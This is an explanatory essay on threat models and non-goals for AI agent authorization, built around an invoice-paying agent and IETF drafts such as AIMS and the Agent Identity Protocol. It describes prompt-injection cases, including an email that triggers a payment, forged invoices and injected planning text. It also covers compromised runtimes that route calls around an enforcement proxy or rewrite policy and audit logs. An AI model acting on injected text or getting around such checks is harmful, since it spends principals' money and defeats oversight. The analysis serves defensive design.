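# Stating non-goals for AI agent authorization: compromised runtimes, stolen keys and authorized misuse

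## What an agent authorization system checks, and what a threat model leaves out

An agent authorization system decides whether a request from an AI agent may go ahead. An agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and calls tools or services to carry them out, such as reading a mailbox, changing a file or paying a bill. The system bases its decision on the agent's identity, its credentials and a policy written in advance. Most of the mechanisms involved are older than language models. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to software agents, with a focus on AI. In practice, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only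 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them use credentials meant for people.

An agent authorization system's guarantees depend on its designers' assumptions that the software running the agent is sound, that the agent's keys are secret, and that someone wants the requests the policy permits. Any of these assumptions can be false. A non-goal is an attack or failure that the designers say their system does not defend against, and it usually concerns one of these assumptions.

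### One payment, from grant to transfer

For example, a company might let an agent pay its invoices, up to $5,000 per payment and $20,000 per day. The company is the principal, the person or organization on whose authority the agent acts. The agent's runtime is the process and host that run it, build its requests and hold its credentials. A gateway on a separate machine is the enforcement point, the component that allows or refuses a request before it reaches the payment service.

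1. The finance manager grants the authority by entering both limits in the gateway's policy. She could instead have given the model a card number and told it to keep to a budget, but South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, point out that a budget in a prompt is only as good as the model's reliability and its resistance to attack.
2. The runtime obtains a credential. It identifies itself to an authorization server, which issues an access token, a string that stands for the permission. This one expires after ten minutes.
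3. The model proposes an action. It reads an emailed invoice for $3,200 and outputs a structured call with the payment tool, the payee and the amount. The runtime turns the call into a network request and attaches the token.
4. The gateway checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether the authorization server issued it for use at this gateway. Then it looks up whether this agent may make payments, compares $3,200 with the $5,000 limit, and adds it to the day's total. If the agent has already paid out $17,500 since midnight, the new total would be $20,700, and the gateway refuses.
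5. If every check succeeds, the payment service transfers the money and the gateway records the new total.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself. They accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions. But training only makes compliance more likely, and an enforcement point has to refuse every unauthorized action.

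Where the company puts the check also affects what information it has and how easily it can be bypassed. A guard close to the model can have access to the user's task and what the agent has been reading, but other code may be able to call the tool without going through it. A check at the service is hard to avoid but often has little information beyond the identity of whoever holds the credential. Surapani and colleagues compare six placements and find that none both covers the whole workflow and controls the boundary. The gateway in the invoice example is near the service end. It receives a token, a payee and an amount, but not the email.

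### Identity, permission and intent

South and colleagues distinguish authentication, which confirms who is making the request, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do. Step 4 includes both. An agent can pass authentication and fail authorization, as when the invoice agent identifies itself correctly but asks to pay $6,000.

Intent is what the principal wanted done, as distinct from what anybody wrote, signed or permitted. Suppose a supplier sends the same $3,200 invoice twice and the agent pays both copies. Authentication and authorization succeed both times, but the company wanted to pay only once. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a valid credential establishes the agent's identity but doesn't determine its next action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key's holder signed something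 from proof that a human understood and intended the particular result. Cryptography reliably supplies the first kind of proof, but they think adding more of it cannot supply the second.

### What a token proves

In the simplest design, the ten-minute token is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, part of the family of standards that many web services use to grant limited access, define this as a token that anyone who holds a copy can use in any way that any other holder can, so a thief's request looks just like the runtime's. They therefore require client software to keep the tokens from leaking. To limit the damage from a leak, they also recommend that tokens last an hour or less and work only with the intended service.

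Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself, because the authorization server ties the token to a public key and the runtime must sign a fresh statement with the matching private key for each request. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a signature that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The signature does not cover the body of the request, where a payee and an amount would normally go. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the scheme simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. They also warn that a valid proof alone does not justify access.

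A token can also record on whose behalf the agent acts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while representing someone else. The token typically names both, so the payment record can show "invoice agent, for the finance manager". Under impersonation, the record would show only the manager's name. Existing specifications do not define a consistent format for recording delegation, so McGuinness (2026) proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft. Surapani and colleagues note that tokens under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools, do not identify the human sponsor.

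### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy called a program a confused deputy if it holds its authority legitimately but uses it for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff had licensed a compiler to write files in the system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because of the compiler's license, and debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own license and the user's permissions, with no way to specify which one a given write should use. His remedy was the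 capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply permission to write to the billing file, which the user did not have.

An agent that reads email can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, in which someone tries to change what the agent does by placing text in material it reads. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent only to summarize an inbox full of invoices. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent hands the request to a second agent that deals with finance, without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

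In a similar example with a calendar, Surapani and colleagues show an enforcement point blocking the attack both because the call falls outside the permission the user delegated and because its details come from an untrusted source. These tests work for an agent that only summarizes, but they protect an agent that pays invoices much less. The invoice agent has permission to make payments, and every invoice it reads, genuine or forged, is untrusted text that supplies a payee and an amount, so a strict rule against acting on such text would stop it from paying anyone.

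### Assumptions, guarantees and non-goals

A threat model describes the assets worth protecting, the attacker's capabilities, the designers' assumptions, and the guarantees that follow if the assumptions hold. A short one for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Part | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Assets | The company's money and its record of who authorized each payment |
| Attacker's capabilities | Sending email to the company, intercepting network traffic, calling the gateway from any machine |
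| Assumptions | The runtime executes only the company's code; the agent's key is secret; the company wants the payments that its policy permits; the gateway, authorization server and payment service work correctly |
| Guarantees | Only the agent's own software can pay through the gateway; no payment exceeds $5,000; a day's payments do not exceed $20,000; the company pays only what it means to pay |

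The last guarantee is already doubtful, because an attacker who can send email can send an invoice. Writing the parts side by side makes such conflicts easier to find.

The assumptions also determine which components need the most care. CS 161, a computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley, defines the trusted computing base as the portion of a system that must operate correctly for its security goals to hold. Anything outside it can misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating those goals. Which components belong in the base therefore depends on the goal. For the $20,000 limit, the base includes the gateway, its clock and its running total, as well as the payment service, which must accept orders only from the gateway. It also includes the authorization server, which holds the issuer key used to sign credentials, because anyone with that key can create new agents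 with fresh limits. The model and the runtime are outside the base because the gateway stops payments at $20,000 whatever they send. A guarantee that only the agent's own software can pay would add the runtime to the base, and a guarantee that the company pays only what it means to pay would add the model as well.

A guarantee is therefore a conditional statement. Write the assumptions as A₁, A₂ and A₃ and the guarantee as G, and the designers' claim is:

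(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → G

If A₂ is false, the claim can still be true, but it no longer gives any reason to believe G. Stating a non-goal means naming such an assumption and disclaiming what happens when it fails. G might still hold. For example, a thief with the agent's key still faces the $20,000 limit if the gateway counts payments by agent, but a limit that restarted with each new token would offer very little protection.

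Fett and colleagues give a good example of a stated exclusion. Their scheme assumes that no hostile code runs inside the client, the program that holds the key. They explain why this attack is out of scope, as the IETF's RFC 3552 requires, saying that at this layer there is "most likely no feasible defense" apart from keeping such code out. They note that an attacker who gets code into the client cannot extract a non-exportable key, but can make new proofs with it while the client is online. Surapani and colleagues' threat model is less clear. It excludes tampering with model weights, interference during training and hardware compromise, "except where they directly affect runtime authorization". Compromising the hardware under an agent's credentials does affect runtime authorization, so it is hard to tell which hardware attacks are excluded.

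A list of limitations can mix non-goals with accepted risks, unfinished features and known bugs. An accepted risk is a loss that someone responsible has considered and decided to bear. If the company revokes the agent's key at the authorization server at noon, a token issued at 11:59 still works until 12:09 unless the gateway checks every token with that server, and the company may decide that the extra check isn't worth it. An unfinished feature is a defense that the designers intend to build, such as proof of possession in a product that still uses bearer tokens. A known bug breaks a guarantee even when every assumption holds. For example, if two payments arrive together, the gateway might read the same running total for both and let the day's payments exceed $20,000. Calling that a non-goal would excuse the designers from something they promised. If a list says only that "the system does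 not protect against stolen tokens", the reader can't tell whether a fix is coming, whether anyone has agreed to bear the loss, or whether the designers consider the problem someone else's responsibility.

### Three payments that pass every check

Suppose the company loses $4,800 on a day when the agent has paid nothing else.

In one version, a software package that the agent depends on is malicious. It runs inside the runtime, builds a request to pay the attacker, attaches the current token and signs the proof with the agent's key. It can do this without the model proposing anything. The gateway receives a valid token, a valid proof, a permitted action and an amount under both limits, so it allows the payment. Hardware that blocks export of the key does not help, because the malicious code can use the key without exporting it. If the company had put the enforcement point inside the runtime,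 the code might have been able to skip the check.

The attacker could instead copy the agent's private key, perhaps from a carelessly stored backup, and use it from another computer. If the same key identifies the agent to the authorization server, the attacker can fetch a fresh token every ten minutes until somebody revokes the key. If the attacker had copied only a bearer token, access would have ended within ten minutes. The gateway again receives a valid token and a valid proof. The only difference may be an unfamiliar network address, which the policy doesn't check. The attack works even if the agent's own runtime is uncompromised or switched off.

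Non-exportable keys help against copying. Attestation, which is signed evidence about the hardware or software that holds a key or runs a program, can show the authorization server that a key is non-exportable. Even then, an attacker may not need continued access to the client. Fett and colleagues describe one who runs code in the client once, signs a batch of proofs with future dates, and takes them away along with the token. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose.

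The payment can also go wrong when the runtime is uncompromised and the key is secret. Suppose a forged invoice for $4,800 arrives by email, the model accepts it as real, and the agent asks to pay it. The gateway receives an authentic request from the right agent, under both limits. This is authorized misuse, a harmful or unwanted action that the policy permits. It can also happen without anyone deceiving the agent, since the model might misread $480 as $4,800 or be malicious. A stricter policy would catch some of these payments. For example, a list of approved payees would block a transfer to a stranger, but not a second payment to a real supplier. The spending limits cap the loss at an amount designers can calculate. To recognize the forgery, the gateway would need a purchase order to compare with the invoice or a person to ask, and the request provides neither.

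## How internet standards state excluded attacks: RFC 3552 and the IETF agent identity draft

Fett and colleagues were following IETF guidance from 2003 when they excluded hostile code inside the client and explained why. The IETF publishes its specifications as numbered Requests for Comments (RFCs), and every RFC must have a Security Considerations section. Rescorla and Korver (2003) thought that these sections had been "relatively weak" and explained how to write better ones in RFC 3552, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. RFC authors have to state which attacks are out of scope and why. For the attacks in scope, they have to state which ones the protocol resists and which ones still work against it.

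RFC 3552 says a threat model should identify the threats that concern the designers and explicitly rule out others. It notes that nearly every security system is vulnerable to an attacker with enough determination and resources. Every design therefore has limits, and readers are better off if the specification states them.

### Trusted ends, hostile network

In its best-known exclusion, RFC 3552 assumes that nobody has compromised the end-systems, the computers at either end of an exchange, because protecting an exchange when one end is compromised is "extraordinarily difficult". It does assume that an attacker on the network can read, delete, alter and forge messages almost at will.

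RFC 3552 adds that designers can still limit the damage when an end system is compromised. Excluding an attack therefore doesn't settle what the design should do about it. For example, the invoice agent's $20,000 daily limit caps the loss if malicious code gets into the runtime, even though it can't keep that code out.

In the invoice example, the runtime and the gateway are the end-systems for a payment request, so a malicious package inside the runtime is out of scope under the 2003 assumption. The copied key is harder to classify, because an attacker who finds it in a backup doesn't have to break into the runtime or tamper with the network. Any protocol that relies on a key assumes that the key stays secret.

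The forged invoice doesn't fit RFC 3552's threat model, because nobody compromised an end-system or interfered with the network. RFC 3552 does describe misbehavior by authorized users, which it calls inappropriate usage. Its example is someone who may send email but not files above a certain size. The invoice agent, however, broke no rule. Elsewhere, RFC 3552 says that machines should serve only "the purposes that the owners intend", which treats intent as part of security, but its threat model for protocols doesn't include intent. There was little reason to include it in 2003, because client software then didn't take instructions from the documents it opened.

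### Arkko and Farrell's objection

By 2020, the assumption about end-systems had critics inside the IETF. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, Arkko and Farrell (2020) argued that a threat model limited to communications was becoming outdated, partly because the IETF had succeeded in protecting communications. Encryption covered most traffic on many networks, so attackers had turned to easier targets such as supply chains, users' devices and companies that a government could coerce. Services had also gathered personal data into large central stores, and some endpoints acted against their users' interests.

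They supported this with documented cases, including malware in curated app stores, VPN providers that misrepresented which countries their servers were in, and a 2011 attack that affected 4.5 million DSL modems in Brazil. They chose these cases to motivate the discussion and didn't claim the list was complete, so the cases show that hostile endpoints are a real problem, but not how far attacks have shifted from networks to endpoints.

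Their best example may be the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. Encrypting the lookups makes each one more private. But the first browsers to do this sent most lookups to a few very large providers, which became attractive targets for surveillance and denial-of-service attacks. An author who considered only the communication channel would see the privacy gain and miss the new risk.

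Arkko and Farrell called the 2003 model "important and still valid", but said it was no longer sufficient by itself. In July 2020 they proposed new wording in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*. Rescorla and Korver had assumed that "the end-systems" in an exchange were uncompromised. Arkko and Farrell's shortest change would have each designer assume this only about "the end-system" implementing the protocol, and limit the damage if the other parties become compromised or act against that end-system's interests.

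Under the new wording, the designers of the invoice agent's gateway could still assume that the gateway was sound, but they would have to plan for a compromised runtime. The runtime's designers would have to consider what a compromised gateway could do with the tokens it receives. The forged invoice is also partly covered, because a runtime whose model has treated a forgery as genuine is acting against the company's interests even though no one has compromised it. The new wording would still exclude hostile code inside one's own software, so Fett and colleagues could have kept their exclusion for the client.

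Arkko and Farrell also offered longer additions, and Eric Rescorla, who had co-written the original, contributed much of that text together with Chris Wood. It describes the 2003 passage as "technically correct" and then lists ways in which newer protocols survive a temporary compromise:

- Forward security protects old traffic. An attacker who steals a long-term key today can't use it to decrypt last month's messages, if both sides have deleted the temporary keys they used at the time.
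- Post-compromise security protects later traffic. After a break-in, the protocol replaces its keys so that an attacker who only listens eventually loses access.
- Short-lived keys reduce the time for which a stolen key is useful.
- Limits on delegation help when an attacker can use a key without obtaining a copy of it.

The same text deals with trusted third parties, such as the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. A third party that misbehaves can defeat the security of everything that depends on it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, is designed to stop an authority from issuing a valid certificate without publishing it, so that outsiders can detect some kinds of misconduct. In an agent authorization system, the equivalent third party is whoever holds the issuer key.

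Rescorla's response to the proposal is probably the most telling, since he kept the old assumption without defending it as sufficient. Arkko and Farrell had also discussed the topic at an IETF security meeting, and they invited comments on the model-t mailing list. They wanted any revision to be short because IETF participants have limited time for their security sections, and they weren't sure that their longer memo should become an RFC.

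Neither text got past the Internet-Draft stage. Internet-Drafts are working documents that lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. The IETF lists the latest revision of the longer memo as expired, and the July proposal had an expiry date of January 15, 2021. Fett and colleagues still used the 2003 guidance when they published their scheme in 2023.

### Listing attackers by what they can do

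RFC 3552 also suggests sorting attacks by the capabilities they require, which is more precise than only separating trusted endpoints from a hostile network. For example, someone who can only read network traffic can steal an unencrypted password, while someone who can send messages but not read the replies can mount different attacks.

RFC 9700, the IETF's security guidance for OAuth, applies the method to access tokens. It lists attackers by capability, including one who has already obtained an access token. Arkko and Farrell had cited OAuth as evidence that it helps to consider what a compromised endpoint can do to uncompromised ones.

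Once the list includes such an attacker, designers can't just assume that tokens stay secret. They have to work out what the attacker can do next, and how far expiry times, spending limits, proof of possession and single-service tokens would restrict it. The answer is the same whether the token leaked from a log file, a backup or a hacked server, which helps because designers are unlikely to think of every way a token can leak.

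The method depends on someone thinking of the capability. The sender of the forged invoice can only write text that the client will read and may obey. That person can't read traffic and has no token or key. Designers thinking of conventional software wouldn't naturally list such an attacker.

### The agent identity draft

The IETF's main attempt so far to apply all this to AI agents is a draft usually called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), which is separate from the similarly named Agent Identity Protocol draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine existing standards to identify agents, issue their credentials and control their access. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They published the first version in March 2026 and a revision in July. In September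 the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group adopted the work and replaced their draft with a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

The IETF agent identity draft deliberately defines no new protocols. As one of the people behind it wrote in IDPro's *Assembly Required*, "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." According to the minutes of a June 2026 IETF meeting, *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the project but compared the draft to a "shopping list of standards" because it was unclear how its two main families of specifications, WIMSE and OAuth, fit together.

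Kasselman and colleagues' central claim is that an agent is a workload, a running piece of software that needs its own identity, like a database or a billing service. On this view, organizations can identify agents the same way they already identify other workloads.

The claim met some resistance when the draft came up for adoption in July. According to the IETF's minutes, one participant wouldn't support the draft yet because he thought it conflated definitions. Another said she didn't believe all agents were workloads, and asked whether software with only a client ID and a secret would count. Sheffer had raised a related problem in a review of the draft, which Bu (2026) quoted in a reply on the group's mailing list. Workload identity suits software that a company builds and runs itself, but a company that rents an agent from a vendor may have little ability to check the agent's software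 or control its credentials. The July version doesn't discuss this case.

The workload model has another problem, which matters more for non-goals. An ordinary workload's code largely determines its behavior, but an agent's behavior also depends on the text its model has just read. Assuming that "the runtime is sound" therefore means making one assumption about the code and another about the behavior, and workload identity helps only with the first.

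### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues directly address one attack on agents, the use of prompt injection to make the language model reveal credentials. To prevent it, they forbid the model to access the agent's credentials or those for tools and services. Sheffer had asked for this rule in his review, arguing that the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection.

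Keeping credentials away from the model is a good rule but probably weaker than it looks. Kasselman and colleagues write that it stops the model from "using" credentials as well as from exposing them. However, they also describe the agent as authenticating itself when it calls tools that the model's output helps to select. In the forged invoice case, the model outputs a payment of $4,800 and the runtime attaches the token, though the model never has access to it.

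Bu's reply to Sheffer proposed a stricter design that would put signing keys, token requests and proofs of possession behind a separate component. The model or runtime would send that component a limited request, which it could refuse, so a confused model would face an independent check before anything used a credential. Kasselman and colleagues' rule doesn't require such a component. The forged invoice would still get through if the component's policy allowed payments of $4,800 to new payees, but the company would have a place to enforce a better policy.

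### Tasks and policies left out of scope

Suppose the finance manager tells the agent to clear this month's supplier invoices. Kasselman and colleagues call this a mission, a task that a person, a system or another agent gives the agent, usually in ordinary language. Someone or something has to turn the mission into specific permissions, such as access to the payment tool, a $5,000 limit and perhaps a list of payees. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests authorization, and they leave the method out of scope.

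That leaves out a lot, because if the model does the planning, its interpretation of the task determines which permissions the agent requests. The authorization server can refuse a request or ask the user to approve it, but it evaluates only the request, which may already differ from what the finance manager intended.

The format of the authorization policy is also out of scope. Kasselman and colleagues do give a reason here: policies depend heavily on each organization's circumstances and risks. Sheffer thought this reason inadequate. He argued that the decision should depend on whether organizations need a common policy language to work together, especially when agents act across company boundaries, which they might even if their policies differ. The July version keeps the exclusion and recommends against standardizing a format as part of this work.

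Neither exclusion is an attack, so RFC 3552's rule about naming excluded attacks and giving reasons doesn't strictly apply, but both allow attacks that Kasselman and colleagues don't list. For example, an attacker might insert text into the material the agent uses for planning, so that the agent requests broader access than the task needs. Kasselman and colleagues mention prompt injection only in connection with the rule on credentials, and confused deputies only as a pattern that monitoring should detect.

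### Limiting damage without listing attacks

Kasselman and colleagues follow Rescorla and Korver's other advice, to limit the damage, much more closely. They recommend short-lived credentials, require every credential to have an expiry time, and call static API keys an "antipattern".

The IETF agent identity draft also gives an example of a leak. Inside a large service, one component may pass the caller's access token to another, and an attacker may find it in a log file or a crash dump. The attacker can then use it to start a new transaction, for instance with a larger amount. The draft recommends that the service exchange the access token for a transaction token tied to one particular transaction. If the payment service did this for a $3,200 invoice, an attacker who found the transaction token couldn't use it to pay $4,800. The exchange wouldn't help if the original request had wrongly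 been for $4,800, because the transaction token would carry that amount.

The IETF agent identity draft requires a service to stop accepting a credential once it receives notice that the credential has been revoked, but subscribing to those notices is optional. If the company's gateway doesn't subscribe, it complies with the rule and still accepts the revoked token until it expires.

Kasselman and colleagues also leave the form of the runtime checks open. A system is supposed to assess the agent and its environment before it issues or renews a credential, but they require no particular kind of evidence. It might be a signed hardware measurement or only an operator's assertion, and for low risks they accept a single signal. Sheffer asked them to mention checks during operation as well, perhaps with fresh evidence attached to individual messages. The July version still ties the assessment to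 issuing and renewing credentials, so malicious code that arrives just after a renewal can use the credential at least until the next check, unless monitoring catches it first.

### Security considerations by reference

The Security Considerations section of the July version has two short paragraphs. Kasselman and colleagues state that the security considerations of every specification they reference "apply in full", and they recommend RFC 9700 and a high-security profile of OAuth. The section itself doesn't list any attackers or excluded attacks.

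Citing other specifications makes sense because they contain years of careful work, and copying it would produce a very long section that soon went out of date. But a reader who wants to know what the combined system excludes has a lot to read. The draft has 40 normative references, the ones readers need in order to implement it. Two of them only define words such as "MUST", and 11 of the other 38 were still unfinished drafts in July.

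Unfinished drafts don't always change together. At the July meeting, a participant told the IETF group that the WIMSE architecture no longer matched the WIMSE credentials draft, and the architecture's presenter agreed. Someone also asked about the draft on signed web messages, which lets servers choose whether to sign their responses, and whether an attacker could simply remove the signature. Sheffer, who presented that draft, replied that this was a matter for each deployment to configure. That may well be right, but a company that follows AIMS then has to make that decision, and AIMS doesn't mention it.

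The most useful exclusion for an agent's operator may be the one in Fett and colleagues' specification, which excludes hostile code in the client. That specification isn't among the 40 references in Kasselman and colleagues' agent identity draft, although Brian Campbell co-wrote both documents. Kasselman and colleagues rely on other proof-of-possession mechanisms, so they had no particular need to cite it, but hostile code in the client is a problem for those mechanisms too.

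Some risks come from combining specifications rather than from any single one. Sheffer asked whether a WIMSE credential and an OAuth token should name the same subject when an agent presents both. If they may differ, the gateway could authenticate one identity and authorize another. He also noticed a circular exchange, in which a service exchanges an access token for a transaction token and later uses that to obtain another access token. Transaction tokens have no standard field for the scope of a permission, so it is unclear how the new access token keeps the limits of the old one. The July version still allows this exchange. The OAuth and WIMSE specifications could hardly have covered every such combination in advance, but the people who combine them are in a position to cover the resulting risks.

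For the invoice agent, the reader's task looks roughly like this.

| Failure | What Kasselman and colleagues supply | What the company still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the runtime | An assessment before the system issues or renews credentials | Whether the assessment would detect this code, and whether the code can bypass the gateway |
| Copied agent key | Short-lived credentials; optional hardware protection | Where the key and its backups are, and how quickly someone can revoke it |
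| Leaked access token | Expiry; transaction tokens inside services | Whether the token works for anyone who holds a copy |
| Compromised credential issuer | The cited specifications' own advice | Which identities the issuer can create, and who would notice |
| Forged invoice within the limits | Credentials kept from the model; user approval if the authorization server asks for it | Who turned the task into permissions, and whether anything compares the invoice with an order |

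The July version was a draft, so the working group can still add an attacker list before it publishes an RFC. With a short list, adopters would not each have to assemble this table themselves.

### Following one citation: SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of specifications for identifying workloads, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend it as a mature way to name agents and supply their credentials. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, such as the company, and a path that picks out one workload in it. SPIRE is a widely used implementation. It has a server that signs credentials for the whole trust domain, and a helper program on each machine that identifies the local workloads and delivers their credentials. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

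The damage from a break-in depends on which of these parts the attacker controls. An attacker inside the invoice agent's process can act as the invoice agent. A stolen copy of a short-lived credential soon expires, but SPIRE renews credentials automatically, so malicious code that stays in the process keeps receiving new ones as long as the checks succeed.

An attacker who takes over the whole machine also controls the helper program, and can obtain credentials for every workload that the server has assigned to that machine. If the invoice agent shares a machine with a payroll agent, the attacker can act as both, even if the payroll agent has no flaws. A company can reduce this risk by running sensitive agents on separate machines, but it would have to know that the machine is the relevant boundary, which AIMS doesn't state.

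Control of the signing server is the worst case, because the attacker can create a valid credential for any identity in the trust domain. They could sign one in the invoice agent's name and make payments from anywhere. If the gateway's policy accepts any agent in the company's domain, they could also invent new agents with fresh limits.

The forgery might also be hard to notice. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions, with the agent's identifier, the requested action and the outcome, but their minimum list of events doesn't include issuing credentials. The gateway's log would therefore show what looked like a legitimate agent making permitted payments. To detect the forgery, someone would have to compare that log with an independent record of the credentials the company meant to issue, much like the public logs that Certificate Transparency provides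 for websites.

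## A compromised runtime that avoids the check: the Agent Identity Protocol draft

*Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) lists two attacks as out of scope, while Kasselman and colleagues list none. The protocol's enforcement point is a proxy between the agent and its tools, and both attacks involve calls that reach a tool without going through the proxy.

Cao and Arango Gutierrez submitted the draft to the IETF on March 16, 2026, as individuals, without the backing of a working group. It expired on September 17, and no later version seems to have appeared.

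Several other drafts share the abbreviation AIP. Prakash (2026) published *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* eleven days later, and Singla's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026) was in its fourth version by June. OpenA2A AIP, also on the IETF's site, has its prefix because of this overlap. The drafts have different exclusions. In a May version on the IETF's site, Singla put preventing prompt injection out of scope, while Cao and Arango Gutierrez treat it as the main threat their proxy addresses.

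### From registration to a decision

With Cao and Arango Gutierrez's proxy as its gateway, the invoice agent would make a payment like this.

1. The company registers the agent once. It sends a registry the agent's public key and an identifier for the company, and the registry returns an Agent ID. The agent keeps the private key.
2. Before each tool call, the runtime builds a token containing the Agent ID, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, a random number and the time. It signs the token with the private key and attaches it to the call.
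3. The proxy intercepts the call and makes five checks. The token must be present, the registry must list the agent as active, and the signature must match the registered key. The proxy must not have seen the random number before, and the timestamp can be at most 300 seconds old or 30 seconds ahead.
4. The proxy applies the agent's policy file. It denies any tool that isn't on the allowlist, compares arguments with text patterns and length limits, and scans them for sensitive data such as cloud access keys.
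5. The proxy allows the call and forwards it, denies it and returns an error, or holds it until a person approves. By default, a held call fails after five minutes without an answer.
6. The proxy adds the outcome to an audit log.

The signed hash improves on Fett and colleagues' scheme, which doesn't sign the body of a request. But none of the five checks compares the hash or the tool's name with the call. A proxy that made only these checks would accept a token signed for a $3,200 payment on a request to pay $4,800. The attacker would have to intercept the original request before the proxy received it, because the random number works only once. One more check would prevent this attack. The omission is probably an oversight rather than a non-goal, since Cao and Arango Gutierrez write that the hash "binds the token to the specific arguments being passed".

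Calls held for approval have a similar problem. When the policy requires approval for a tool, the proxy's sequence sends the call straight to the approver and skips the argument and data checks. Suppose the company requires approval for payments and forbids amounts over $5,000. The approver could receive a $6,000 request that the rule should have stopped, and the payment would go through if they approved it.

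The policy format also can't express all of the invoice agent's policy. A text pattern can describe amounts up to $5,000, but the format has no running total, so the company would have to enforce the $20,000 daily limit somewhere else.

### Why the second exclusion matters more

Cao and Arango Gutierrez write that AIP does not protect against "a compromised agent runtime that routes calls around the proxy" or "tool servers that accept calls from sources other than the proxy".

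Suppose a malicious package inside the runtime sends a $4,800 payment order directly to the payment service. If the service accepts any caller with a valid access token, the payment succeeds and the proxy's policy is never applied. If it accepts calls only from the proxy, it refuses the order. Bypassing the proxy is therefore dangerous only if some tool accepts calls that don't come through it.

A tool that accepts calls from outside the proxy is a problem even when the runtime isn't compromised, because an employee's forgotten script or a thief with a copied access token could also bypass the proxy.

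Cao and Arango Gutierrez's design makes this situation likely. They wanted companies to be able to add the proxy without changing their tools, so it "adds no new requirements on tool servers". The agent still presents its own OAuth token or API key to each tool. A compromised runtime therefore already has the credentials it needs to call the tool directly. It doesn't need the signing key, because only the proxy checks the agent's signature.

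Many tools are probably less strict than the payment service. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), access control is optional under the protocol and many implementations omit authentication. Other processes on a user's machine may also be able to reach a local tool server, according to the protocol's own security guidance.

The principle that tools should accept calls only through the enforcement point is older than AI agents. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, includes it among the network requirements, with exceptions for infrastructure such as DNS servers. A company could apply it here in a few ways:

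- It can configure its own tools to accept only the proxy's identity. Cao and Arango Gutierrez allow the proxy to identify itself with a SPIFFE credential, but they don't require tools to reject everyone else.
- For an outside service such as GitHub, which the company can't reconfigure, it can give the API key to the proxy and not to the agent. Cao and Arango Gutierrez describe something similar for large organizations, where the proxy presents a token on the agent's behalf.
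- It can make the tools verify the agent's token themselves. Prakash takes this approach in a related paper, *AIP* (2026), where a tool server can declare that it rejects anonymous calls. The company then has to modify every tool server, which is the work that Cao and Arango Gutierrez were trying to avoid.

### The proxy on a developer's machine

Cao and Arango Gutierrez recommend starting with a localhost proxy, a single program that runs beside the AI client on the developer's machine. According to the Agent Identity Protocol roadmap, the project's developers released the proxy in January 2026 and were still working on a version for Kubernetes, which runs software in containers.

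The localhost proxy reads its policy from a file in the developer's home directory and keeps its audit log in a local database. If the agent runs under the developer's account, malicious code in the runtime can normally edit the policy, rewrite the log, or stop the proxy and start a different one.

According to the Agent Identity Protocol project's documentation, agents cannot read or modify the policy file. The proxy can enforce this for tool calls, and it should, because prompt injection might otherwise cause a model to loosen its own policy with a permitted file-writing tool. But malicious code can open the file without making a tool call, so the proxy cannot block it.

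The proxy also starts the tool server itself and communicates with it through standard input and output, which is better than leaving a network port open for other programs to find. However, malicious code running under the same account could start a second copy of the tool server with the same credentials and send its calls there.

*How to secure agentic AI with Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, a tutorial co-written by Arango Gutierrez, demonstrates the proxy with a policy that permits only listing files. The test server accepts every request it receives, but the proxy blocks a request to delete files before it reaches the server. This shows that the proxy filters the calls sent to it, but the tutorial never tries to reach the server another way. It still concludes that the policy limits the damage from a "compromised or manipulated agent". That conclusion is reasonable for a manipulated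 model in a sound runtime, but for a compromised runtime it contradicts the draft's first exclusion.

### The Kubernetes sidecar

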